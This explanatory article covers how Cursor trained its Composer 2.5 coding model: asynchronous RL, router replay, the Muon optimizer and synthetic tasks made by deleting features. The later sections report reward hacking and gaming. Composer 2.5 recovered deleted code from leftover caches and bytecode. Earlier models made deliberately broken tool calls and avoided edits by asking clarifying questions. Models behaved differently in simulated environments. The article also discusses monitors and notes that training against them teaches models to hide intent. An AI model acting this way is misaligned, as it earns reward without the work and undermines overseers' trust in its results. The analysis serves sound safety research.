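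Cursor uses asynchronous RL, which keeps both the inference GPUs and the training GPUs busy all the time. The inference servers start new rollouts with the latest model they have, while the trainer computes updates from whichever rollouts have finished. The simplest schedule would be to take turns, with the training GPUs waiting while the model finishes a batch of rollouts and the inference GPUs waiting while the trainer updates the model. Dzhulgakov of Fireworks told Sequoia Capital that taking turns leaves about half of the hardware idle.

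A training step for Composer 2 took between 5 and 15 minutes, so the trainer makes two to six updates during a half-hour rollout. The data are no longer fully on-policy, because an older version of the model wrote some of the tokens. Dzhulgakov estimated the loss from this staleness at perhaps a few percent, far less than the gain from keeping the GPUs running.

Cursor reduced the staleness by updating the model's weights (its parameters) in the middle of rollouts. In the month-end bug example, the model might search for the code with the weights from step 40 and edit the file with those from step 41. The searches and results already in the text stay as they are, and the new weights change only the probabilities for the next tokens. The last part of a long rollout therefore comes from a fairly recent version of the model, even if the beginning doesn't.

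### Shipping a terabyte every ten minutes

Cursor ran all of Composer 2's training in one cluster because GPUs that share an update need very fast connections. Inference doesn't need these connections between sites because each rollout can run on a small group of GPUs, so Cursor spread it over several sites in the United States and Europe. Cassano said the run used four clusters in total. Cursor also borrowed GPUs from serving Composer 1.5 during hours when few customers were using it.

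Cassano also disputed a common belief that RL spends most of its compute on inference. Since training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, efficient inference should need only a third as many GPUs as training. Cassano attributed the belief to unoptimized open-source inference software.

Each distant cluster needs the new weights after every step, and a full copy takes up about a terabyte, so Cursor and Fireworks sent only the differences from the previous version. Dzhulgakov explained that RL makes such fine adjustments that many weights don't change in a given step. Rounding probably accounts for much of this. Storing a trillion parameters in a terabyte leaves one byte for each, and a byte can hold only 256 different values, so a tiny adjustment usually rounds back to the value already there.

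Dzhulgakov described the differences as perhaps 20 times smaller than the full model, which would make them about 50 gigabytes. The technical report gives "a handful of gigabytes". The estimates may refer to different stages of the run, or the wording may be imprecise, but either size is practical to send across an ocean. Each site downloaded the differences from shared cloud storage and rebuilt an exact copy of the model, usually in under a minute. The inference servers then paused for about 30 seconds to load it.

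### Router replay

Even with identical weights, the inference servers and the trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the sum. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Inference and training software add in different orders, and a model performs billions of such additions.

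The resulting errors stay small in most models, but in a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi they can change which experts process a token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores 384 experts and picks the eight with the highest scores. If the eighth and ninth scores are nearly equal, a difference in the fifth decimal place can bring in a different expert. The trainer would then adjust an expert that had no part in generating the token and fail to adjust the one that did.

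Router replay removes the disagreement by having the trainer use the same experts as the inference server. For every token, the server sends back the numbers of the experts it used. According to Lockwood's figures, Kimi has 60 layers with experts, so the server sends 480 small numbers per token. The trainer still computes the router's scores for those experts, which lets training improve the router too.

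Cursor added a check to the published method. If the trainer's score for a recorded expert is too low for that expert to be a plausible choice, the trainer ignores the record and uses the router's current choice. Stale weights might cause such a mismatch, because the router may have changed after the server generated the token. Cursor found that the check reduced the worst disagreements between the two programs, measured at the 99th percentile.

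Cursor also had to choose its number formats carefully. To make inference fast, it ran the experts with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, and made the trainer's forward pass match. Such formats use scale factors to stretch these few values over the right range. Nvidia's standard version uses one overall factor for all the tokens that the GPU processes together, so a large number at a late token changes the rounding of every earlier one. This leaks a little information about text that the model has not yet written, and it makes the result depend on which rollouts share a batch. Cursor's RL runs diverged with this format, meaning that the model got worse, so Cursor gave each token its own scale factor. Training also diverged, after roughly a hundred steps, when Cursor used a faster, approximate way of dividing numbers in this format.

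### Hundreds of thousands of virtual machines

Each rollout needs its own computer, where the model can install packages, run tests and break things without affecting anything else. Cursor runs the rollouts on Anyrun, an internal platform that also runs the coding agents its customers start in the cloud. Each rollout's environment is a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a larger physical one, with a full development set-up that can include a browser. One Anyrun cluster manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and can start more than 500 per second. Cursor spread the Composer 2 run over several clusters.

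The speed matters because thousands of virtual machines may have to start at nearly the same moment when the trainer begins a batch of tasks with many attempts at each. They need far more memory and processing power while starting than afterwards, so Anyrun places them according to live readings of each physical computer's load. It can also save a virtual machine's complete state, including its memory, and copy it. Cursor used this to save long rollouts partway, so that a crash wouldn't mean repeating hundreds of tool calls.

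Some of the product's tools, such as semantic search, depend on Cursor's own servers. Cursor kept a duplicate of its production servers for training, so the model could use the real tools without touching customers' systems. The evaluation service also ran fixed versions of the Cursor program and its servers, to measure each saved model as a customer would experience it.

Only part of this system is confirmed for Composer 2.5. Fireworks AI wrote that the model's RL rollouts ran on the Fireworks platform, alongside inference for Cursor's customers. Cursor has not published details of asynchronous updates, compressed differences, router replay or the number of virtual machines for the new model. It would be surprising if Cursor had dropped them, because the model has the same trillion parameters and experts, its rollouts are at least as long, and all four solve problems that come with that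 combination.

### Muon, a different optimizer for continued pretraining

Cursor did publish one clear change to how it trains, a switch to a different optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients, the computed directions of improvement, into changes to the parameters. Cursor used AdamW, the most common choice, for Composer 2's continued pretraining and Muon for Composer 2.5.

AdamW treats every parameter separately. It keeps a running average of that parameter's gradients, called momentum, and divides it by their typical recent size. Parameters with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts. Muon instead works on a whole matrix, a rectangular table of parameters that turns one list of numbers into another. It also keeps a running average, but then orthogonalizes it. Every matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions by certain factors, called singular values,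 and orthogonalizing sets all those factors to 1:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

*V* contains the input directions, *U* the matching output directions, and Σ the factors. A small case shows how this differs from AdamW. Suppose the momentum for a two-by-two matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

This maps the input (1, 1) to (1.9, 1.9), scaling that direction by 1.9. It maps (1, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), scaling that direction by only 0.1. The update would mostly teach the model what to do when both inputs rise together, and teach it very little about what to do when they differ.

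On its first step, AdamW keeps only the sign of each entry, apart from a separate shrinking of the weights. All four entries become 1, and the input (1, −1) now gives (0, 0), so the weak direction has disappeared entirely. Muon turns *M* into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

which stretches both directions by exactly 1. The usual explanation for why this helps is that a few strong directions dominate the gradients of large models, while the weak ones carry rarer patterns that are still worth learning. It can also amplify noise, so the case for Muon rests mostly on results.

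Those results include Kimi K2 itself. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says the company chose Muon because it is token-efficient, meaning that the model learns more from the same amount of text. Muon also caused instability, which Moonshot controlled by limiting the size of certain attention weights. When Cursor switched from AdamW to Muon, it returned to the optimizer used to train its base model. It gave no reason for the change and published no comparison on its own data. If Muon did help the model learn more from each token, the 1.9-fold increase in compute understates how much more it learned in pretraining.

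Cursor describes using Muon for continued pretraining but has not named the optimizer for Composer 2.5's RL. Composer 2's RL used Adam.

### Orthogonalizing by multiplication

Finding *U*, Σ and *V* exactly is slow on GPUs, which are built for multiplying matrices. The Newton-Schulz iteration gets to nearly the same result by multiplication alone. First the program divides the matrix by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then, in the simplest version, it repeats this step:

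$$X_{k+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}X_k - \tfrac{1}{2}X_kX_k^{\top}X_k$$

The product in the last term has the same directions as *X* but cubed singular values, so each round changes a singular value *s* to 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³ and leaves the directions unchanged. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while a value of 1 stays at 1. Small values take longer because each round multiplies them by only about 1.5, so 0.05 needs nine rounds to reach 0.98. Common versions of Muon use a longer formula that raises small values faster and stops when all of them are roughly 1. Cursor hasn't published its formula or the number of rounds.

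Cursor orthogonalizes each expert separately, and does the same for each attention head, a unit that works in parallel with others and compares tokens in its own way. Software often stores all the experts of a layer in one stacked block and all the heads in another. Treating a stack as one large matrix would make the update to one expert depend on the gradients of all the others.

A trillion parameters do not fit on one GPU, so training programs split matrices into pieces, called shards, and spread them over many GPUs. AdamW can work on each shard separately because it needs only each parameter's own history, but Newton-Schulz needs the whole matrix.

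Cursor solves this by having GPUs exchange pieces of matrices. Suppose eight expert matrices of the same shape are split across eight GPUs, so that each GPU holds one eighth of every matrix. The GPUs exchange pieces until each has one complete matrix, orthogonalize all eight at the same time, and send the pieces back. Each matrix is processed as it would be on a single large machine, so Cursor loses no accuracy, and no GPU repeats another's work. While some pieces are in transit, the GPUs work on other matrices. Cursor reports an optimizer step of 0.2 seconds on the trillion-parameter model. It does not report the length of a complete training step, so Muon's share of that time is unknown, but at that speed it is unlikely to slow training much.

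### Separate layouts for experts and everything else

Nearly all of those parameters belong to experts. According to Lockwood's figures, each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in each layer, plus one that is always active. The 376 unused experts account for the difference between the 1.04 trillion total parameters and the 32.6 billion active ones, so each expert has about 2.7 billion parameters across all layers. Everything outside the experts has about 8 or 9 billion, less than 1% of the total.

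Cursor therefore divides the expert and non-expert weights differently. Its system, hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP), keeps several complete copies of the model. Each copy is spread over a group of GPUs, and the groups average their gradients. The non-expert weights need only small groups, often within one server or rack, where connections are fastest. The expert weights use much wider groups, which also spreads out most of the work for Muon.

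Separate layouts also let the same GPUs serve both context parallelism and expert parallelism. Cursor's context parallelism splits each long text across two GPUs. Its expert parallelism splits each layer's 384 experts across eight GPUs, so each GPU holds 48. A single shared layout would need at least 2 × 8 = 16 GPUs, but separate layouts need only eight. These eight work as four pairs in the attention layers, where each pair handles its own text, and as one group in the expert layers.

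Much of this was already in place for Composer 2, although Cursor presents it as part of the improved training system for Composer 2.5. Composer 2's continued pretraining also used separate layouts for expert and other weights, with the same settings of two and eight. For Composer 2's RL, Cursor raised the first setting from two to eight because rollouts are much longer than pretraining texts. Cursor has not published the RL setting for Composer 2.5.

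## How the harder coding tasks were made

Cursor says Composer 2.5 began solving most of its training tasks during its RL run. When training compares several attempts at the same task, the model learns little from tasks it nearly always passes. To keep the model improving, Cursor selected harder tasks and created new ones during the run.

### Why solved tasks stop teaching

For a task that the model solves with probability *p* and attempts *G* times, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of uniform results, which teach the model nothing:

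$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all the attempts pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail. Whatever remains is the chance of mixed results:

| Chance of solving the task | Mixed results with 8 attempts | With 16 attempts | With 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 72% |

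The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves only 5% of the time also gives mixed results in 34% of groups of eight.

Larger groups catch more of the rare failures, but nearly all the compute goes into attempts that hardly change the model. In 128 attempts at a task with a 95% success rate, about 122 pass, and each of those has an advantage of only about +0.05.

The waste is large in practice. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) measured the share of groups with mixed results in runs with eight attempts per prompt. Over the first 200 training steps, the share averaged about 34% for the smallest of three models, which had 0.6 billion parameters, and 44% to 49% for the larger two. The smallest model lost most of its groups because every attempt failed. In the larger models, more of the loss came from groups in which every attempt succeeded, which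 is the problem Cursor describes.

Composer may still have learned something from a group in which all eight attempts passed, because Cursor's reward for Composer 2 also covered style and effort. The model could learn from such a group to solve the task with less effort or more neatly, but not to solve any task it had been failing.

### Selecting harder tasks

Cursor says it selected harder tasks for Composer 2.5 "dynamically throughout the run" but has not published how. For Composer 2, it selected them using signals such as the number of turns and thinking tokens.

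Turns and thinking tokens are easy to count, but they measure effort, and a model also spends a lot of effort on broken tasks. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sorted tasks by how often a model solved them and then checked their quality. Tasks the model never solved were much more often faulty, with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the request. A rule that favors long rollouts could therefore fill the training run with bad tasks unless another filter removes them first.

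Selecting hard tasks also uses them up. If Cursor used each prompt only once, as it had for Composer 2, selection alone would have left it with the easy ones.

### Adjusting tasks to the model

Cursor doesn't explain how it created tasks to suit the model's current ability. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, used to train a model with only 4 billion parameters. A second model writes a request, a reference solution and hidden tests for a real codebase. The model in training then attempts the task several times. If it always passes or always fails, the second model revises the task and the cycle repeats. For most of the run, the target success rate was 50%.

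Sometimes rewording the request is enough to change a task's difficulty. One task involved finding the narrowest interval that contains a given share of some data. The first version didn't specify whether points exactly on the boundary count, and the model never solved it. Another version named the faulty class and method and gave an input that triggered the error, and every attempt passed. A third defined the interval precisely without revealing where the fault was, and half the attempts passed. The code, reference solution and tests were the same each time.

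Kim and colleagues made about 300 tasks in each of five rounds. Over those rounds, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, rose from 39.4% to 61.5%. The first round raised it to 49.1%, while training on about 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty instead raised it to 48.0%. The synthetic tasks were about as useful as the real ones, and Kim and colleagues could make more whenever the previous batch became too easy for the model.

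By the fifth round, the same method was bringing smaller gains, so Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger model for writing tasks and lowered the target success rate to at most 50%. The new task descriptions averaged 117 words, down from 227 in the fourth round. Bug fixes made up 41% of the new tasks, down from 85% in the first round, while requests for features and restructuring became more common.

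### Autoinstall: getting the codebase to run

The codebase has to run for any of this to work. If a package is missing, every attempt at a task may fail for the same reason, and the model learns nothing from that group of attempts. Some companies sell ready-made RL environments, but Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor didn't use them, because a model can turn a public GitHub project into an environment by installing everything the project depends on. Projects that need other services running are harder to set up. For example, a model needs a running database to test a change to the database's structure.

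Installing arbitrary projects automatically was still difficult in 2025. *PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) cites one pipeline that succeeded on 31% of Python projects. The best result it cites on a set of 329 projects chosen for being hard to install was 22 projects installed.

Cursor's system for this is called autoinstall. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, by Jain, Warner and Zhai, describes how the system used the older Composer 1.5 to prepare environments for training Composer 2. It uses two agents so that the one installing the project doesn't also decide what counts as success.

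The first agent explores the project and proposes ten commands that should run if the installation is correct, with a general description of the output each should give. Typical commands install packages, run tests or start a program. The system picks three of the ten and gives them to a second agent, along with the project in its original state. That agent installs what it needs and tries to get the three commands working. The system then runs all three and compares their output with the descriptions. If any of them fails, the second stage starts again. After five failures, Cursor discards the environment.

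Jain and colleagues tried this on Celo, a large blockchain project. Its documentation was sparse, so the first agent also searched the project's website for instructions. Most of the commands it proposed were installations or tests, but one ran a minimal application from the documentation. The second agent found that Celo needed several other pieces of software, including Foundry, and looked up how to install it. It couldn't get the application to start on its first try, but on its second it invented a user account so that the application could start locally, and the installation passed.

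Such stand-ins are common. The agent may write missing files, add placeholder images, fill a database with fake tables or imitate an online storage service. This makes many more projects usable, but the tests then show only that the code works with the stand-ins. The five-try limit may also exclude many large, hard-to-set-up projects like those professional developers work on. Cursor doesn't report how many environments it discarded.

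Composer 2 may well have done this job for Composer 2.5, though Cursor hasn't confirmed that it used autoinstall for the newer model. Jain and colleagues expected Composer 2 to be better at the job than Composer 1.5 because it scored well above that model on Terminal-Bench, which includes set-up tasks.

### Feature deletion, step by step

Cursor has published one example of a synthetic task for Composer 2.5, feature deletion. An agent receives a codebase with many tests and removes a feature so that everything else still works. The training task is to rebuild the feature.

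For example, a program for a small public library might have 120 tests. The file `loans.py` records who has borrowed which book, `reminders.py` emails people whose books are due, and `fines.py` charges for late returns. Eight of the tests cover fines, so the deleting agent chooses that feature.

The reminders use a function in `fines.py` that counts the days between two dates, so the agent moves this function to another file before deleting `fines.py`. It also removes the lines in `loans.py` that add a fine when someone returns a book. The program still starts, lends books and sends reminders. The eight tests for fines now fail, and the other 112 pass.

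The code that belongs to a feature is harder to identify in a large codebase. *FeatureBench* (2026), a test set built by removing features, identifies it by recording which functions call which others while the project's tests run. It starts from the feature's central functions and follows the recorded calls outward, checking which functions other features need. Cursor lets the agent decide which code belongs to the feature.

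The solving model gets the reduced program and a request: "Charge 20 cents for each day a book is late, up to $5. Don't count days when the library is closed." It has to work out where the code for fines belongs, write the calculation and connect it to the returns process. The training system then runs the tests. The eight for fines check the new feature, and the other 112 check that the model hasn't broken anything else. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all 120 pass and 0 otherwise.

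Cursor doesn't say who writes the request or whether the model can see the tests for the missing feature. Other developers hide the tests, because a model that sees them could write code that handles only the tested cases.

Feature deletion has several advantages for RL. The original code proves that a solution exists, and the project's developers have already written the tests. Deleting more code makes the task harder. Since removing a feature is usually easier than building one, a model can set tasks that it can't yet solve reliably. However, remains of the deleted code can let the model cheat.

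### Tests that give the wrong reward

The reward doesn't penalize errors that the tests miss. Suppose the library's tests check a book that is three days late and one late enough to reach the $5 limit, but none covers a day when the library was closed. A solution that wrongly charges for closed days passes, and RL reinforces it. Developers wrote their tests to protect their own working code and didn't expect a model to rebuild the feature from a description, so the tests can easily have such gaps.

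Tests can also reject correct work. One of the eight tests might call an internal function named `_round_fine`, which was in the original code but isn't mentioned in the request. A model that calculates every fine correctly but rounds the amount elsewhere gets a reward of 0. If all the attempts fail for this reason, the model learns nothing from the group. It's worse if one attempt happens to use the right name, because training then reinforces that attempt for a lucky guess and discourages the other correct ones.

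Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, try to avoid both problems by writing new tests. CodeMidas, a system from the Chinese company Xiaomi, removes working functionality from a codebase, much as Cursor does. An agent runs the original code to find the right answers, then writes tests for each requirement in the request. The tests must not check details that the request leaves open. If the request specifies a certain type of error, for example, the test checks the type but not the wording of the message. Ye and colleagues reject a task if one of its tests depends on an internal name and can't be rewritten to check behavior instead.

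Ye and colleagues then run the tests in six fresh copies of the environment. The tests must fail in two copies without the feature and pass in four with the original code restored. A coding agent also attempts each task four times, and another agent reviews whether the tests judged those attempts correctly. Finally, a strong model attempts each task several times, and they keep only the tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A task with uniform results could be too easy, too hard or faulty, and they can discard it without working out which.

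The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two reviewing agents that the American company Reflection uses for its Beam model. One looks for tests that are too strict. Where practical, it writes a different solution that fits the request and checks whether the tests reject it. The other looks for tests that are too weak. It lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to pass those tests with incomplete or incorrect code.

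Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. The Qwen Team compared its reviewing agent's judgments of task quality with human judgments. The best version had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% in judging whether the tests matched the instructions, so about a quarter of its positive labels were wrong. Filtering with such an agent still improved RL results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

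The best evidence on filtering comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained the same model on four sets of tasks. CodeMidas Val is their own set of 200 held-out tasks, and DeepSWE is an outside benchmark of software repairs.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | CodeMidas Val |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

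Adding more tasks helped as long as they were good. Training on 1,000 filtered tasks worked at least as well as training on 8,000 unfiltered ones, though the gap of about half a point on DeepSWE could be chance. Cursor hasn't published how it checks its synthetic tasks, so it is unclear which row of this table its tasks resemble.

### Other methods that break or remove code

Researchers were making tasks by damaging working code well before Composer 2.5. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for about $1,360. They had a language model insert bugs or rewrite functions, used a program to make random changes, undid past improvements, and combined several bugs into one. They kept only the candidates that broke at least one test, which was about half.

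*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both create and fix bugs. The model breaks a codebase and weakens the tests to hide the damage, then tries to repair the code in a separate attempt, where it sees the tests it removed as a specification. RL trains the model in both roles, so the tasks change as the model improves.

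| Source | How it made tasks | Number of tasks | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Breaking code in several ways | 50,137 made; 5,016 solution records used | Imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions | SWE-bench Verified: 6.8% to 40.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | Removing code or undoing past changes | New tasks throughout the run | RL | SWE-bench Verified: up 10.4 points |
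| Kim and colleagues | Writing tasks to suit the current model | About 1,500 | RL | SWE-bench Verified: 39.4% to 61.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | Removing functionality and writing new tests | 5,545 | RL | DeepSWE: 10.0% to 21.7% |

The gains aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the starting models differ and Yang and colleagues' model learned from a stronger model. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

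Two papers suggest that asking a model to "add a bug" is a poor way to make tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on equal numbers of solutions to different kinds of task. It solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Verified after training on deliberately inserted bugs, and between 8.6% and 9.2% after training on three other kinds. Wei and colleagues found that a model left to choose its own bugs mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to understand the project to rebuild them. A mixture of removing code and undoing past changes worked best, which gives Cursor a reason to use other methods alongside feature deletion.

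Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model that breaks the code a larger reward for harder bugs. A bug that the solver fixed in one of eight attempts would earn 0.78, and a bug fixed in seven of eight would earn −0.58. This scheme worked barely better than a flat reward for any valid bug. They suspect that a success rate measured from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. Training only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs did worse than continuously making new ones, which supports Cursor's decision to create tasks during the run.

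Researchers disagree about whether synthetic tasks can match real ones. *SWE-smith* has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,400 real ones, but *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that a model trained on *SWE-smith* was slightly weaker than one trained on SWE-Gym. It concludes that real data is inherently more effective. That seems too broad, because the comparison used imitation, not RL, and the typical *SWE-smith* task changes only five lines of code. In Wei and colleagues' RL experiments, the model that made its own tasks stayed ahead of one trained on human-written issues throughout the run. The solutions in *CodeMidas* are also much larger than those in *SWE-smith*, with a median of 142 lines, and about two thirds of them involve more than one file.

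*Change2Task* (2026) creates tasks by undoing real changes in the current version of a project. It produced 900 working tasks from 1,130 changes. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of both the original tasks and the recreated versions, and the results for individual tasks agreed 89.7% of the time. This suggests that tasks reconstructed by a program can be as difficult as real work.

Other companies have since trained models on tasks made by removing features. Xiaomi used CodeMidas as one of several sources of tasks for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Reflection's method for Beam is even closer to Cursor's. An agent removes a substantial feature and its tests, the remaining tests must still pass, and hidden tests check the rebuilt feature. Reflection used these tasks alongside real ones to cover larger changes across several files, but did not separately report how much they helped.

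### What "25x more synthetic tasks" means

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but it has not published the number of tasks for either model.

Compute puts a rough limit on the share of Composer 2's tasks that were synthetic. In the earlier example with an even split between continued pretraining and RL, the compute for RL grew about 2.8 times. If each task took as much compute as before, Composer 2.5 could have trained on at most 2.8 times as many tasks in total. A 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks would then mean that they made up no more than 2.8/25, or about 11%, of Composer 2's tasks. Harder tasks usually need longer rollouts, which would lower this limit, though fewer attempts per task would raise it. The increase is therefore much easier to explain if Composer 2 used few synthetic tasks.

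Synthetic tasks could be a small part of Composer 2.5's training or most of it, depending on their share in Composer 2. If they were 1% of Composer 2's total, a 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks and a 2.8-fold increase in the total would bring them to 9%. If they started at 10%, the same increases would bring them to 89%.

Cursor mentions "a range of approaches" to making synthetic tasks but describes only feature deletion, so much of the 25-fold increase may have come from other methods. The number of tasks also doesn't show how varied they were. Yang and colleagues got as many as 2,277 tasks from a single project, and a model would probably learn less from the last few hundred than from the same number drawn from new projects.

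Cursor hasn't disclosed how many candidate tasks it rejected, or why. It also hasn't published results from a training run without the extra tasks, which would show how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from them.

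## How the model cheated on its training tasks

A model that has to rebuild a deleted feature can sometimes recover parts of the original instead. Cursor calls this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended work. It reports that Composer 2.5 found more sophisticated workarounds as it became more capable, and describes two of them.

### Recovering deleted code

In the first case, a Python project still contained the cache of a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatches in code, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. The cache stores information about each file so that the next check runs faster. Composer 2.5 found the cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function, meaning the function's name, inputs and result type.

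In the second case, the model found Java bytecode and used it to reconstruct a third-party API, the set of functions that outside software offers to other programs. Java's compiler translates source code into bytecode, which keeps the logic and most of the names, so a decompiler can turn it back into readable code, usually without the comments.

Deleting source code leaves traces like these because development tools store the same information elsewhere. In the library example, an agent deletes `fines.py`, but Python may have saved a compiled version, and the project's Git history may contain every earlier draft. The agent can finish its job without deleting these copies.

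The tests can't detect whether the model wrote a function from the request or copied it from decompiled code. For example, a test might check that the fine for a book returned three days late is 60 cents, and both functions would pass. The evidence of copying is in the earlier tool calls, but the reward depends on what the finished code does.

Finding only a function's signature helps the model a little, because it still has to write the function. The signature would help most where the tests depend on a name the task doesn't mention, such as `_round_fine`. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. In seven it writes working code under other names and fails, and in the eighth it reads the name from the cache and passes. The eighth attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so the update strongly reinforces searching for leftover files. Cursor doesn't say whether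 the tests in its own task depended on an unmentioned name. The Java case is also hard to judge without seeing the task, since developers sometimes decompile a library when its documentation is poor.

Xiaomi had similar trouble with *MiMo-V2.6*. On bug-fixing tasks, agents sometimes downloaded a published file or patch that already contained the fix. Xiaomi cleaned up its environments, then had a separate "hack agent" probe them for remaining leaks. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the process until the agent found no more.

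Cursor has not described a search of this kind for Composer 2.5. For Composer 2, it filtered all internet traffic from the training environments, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the purpose as limiting effects on the outside world, not hiding answers. Robinson said that while Cursor was training a newer model, agents searched Git history and the internet for solutions to public test problems.

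### Loopholes in earlier Composer models

Earlier Composer models exploited gaps in the reward without recovering any code. Two cases come from real-time RL, in which Cursor trains on users' reactions. In one, according to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward.

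If success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. The training never rewards the broken call directly, but it makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, so alternatives such as broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other case, the reward depended partly on the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't measure whether a question was necessary. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stop the decline.

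Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real-time RL. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done. This protection works only if users' reactions count toward the reward. When Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, it also discarded the users' reactions to them.

In a milder case, Composer 2 left long reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added an extra reward to counter the habit. Comments don't affect whether code runs, so they don't change a reward based on tests. The penalty for effort may have encouraged the habit. If it penalized text inside tool calls less than thinking, the model could reduce the penalty by moving its reasoning into a comment. This is only a guess, since the weights in the penalty are unknown.

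### What monitoring can catch

Cursor says it found and diagnosed the two Composer 2.5 cases with "agentic monitoring tools", but doesn't explain the term. It probably means language models that read rollouts and can investigate further on their own, for example by searching the record or opening files. The rollouts are so long that people could read only a tiny sample of them.

Cursor has described one such agent, which it built to audit benchmark runs. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the agent reads the problem and the full record of an attempt, then judges whether the model retrieved a known answer or worked it out. The agent doesn't see whether the attempt passed, so the result can't influence its judgment.

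A monitor for training could have more evidence available. During Composer 2's RL, Cursor could save the state of a virtual machine after a rollout for later inspection. An agent could reopen that machine and check what was in a file the model had read. Cursor doesn't say whether its monitors worked this way.

Cursor also hasn't published how often Composer 2.5 cheated or how much cheating the monitors missed. Both numbers affect how much cheating was rewarded. Suppose the model cheats in 2% of 100,000 rollouts, and a monitor catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 1% of honest rollouts. The monitor catches 1,800 cases and misses 200, which keep their rewards. Another 980 of its flags, about a third of the total, are on honest rollouts.

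Cursor also doesn't say what it did with the cheating rollouts it caught. Leaving them in would have reinforced the cheating, while removing them would have kept them from directly affecting the model. Scoring them as failures would have discouraged cheating but also given the model a reason to avoid detection. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning teaches it to hide its intent.

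A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty for drift. With the penalty, models more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. The comparison covers only a few runs, but Cursor also used a KL penalty for Composer 2. Checking tool calls as well would still reveal the model opening a leftover cache.

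### Behavior in simulated environments

Monitoring during training may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves for customers. In a Sequoia Capital interview published on 26 May 2026, Cassano said the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and has "different behaviors during RL than in production." Cassano explained that the model tries tricks it has learned for getting a better reward in the fake environment. The conversation was about Composer 2, and Cassano gave no examples or measurements.

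Ordinary RL could produce this difference, because the model's input includes file names and command output. If a trick earns rewards only in simulated projects, training can teach the model to use it when it sees details found only there, which could include the fake database tables and placeholder images that Cursor's autoinstall system sometimes creates. The model might then never use the trick in a customer's project, but the rewards would still have made Composer look better in training than it was.

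### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether models that learn to cheat on coding tasks also misbehave elsewhere. They found fairly consistently that cheating spreads to other coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues used RL to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in coding environments with exploitable rewards. They tested it on new problems that it could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. Its cheating rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after.

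A model's method of cheating can change from one set of tasks to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On a different set of programming problems, they instead wrote code that returned the answers to the tests they could see. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits.

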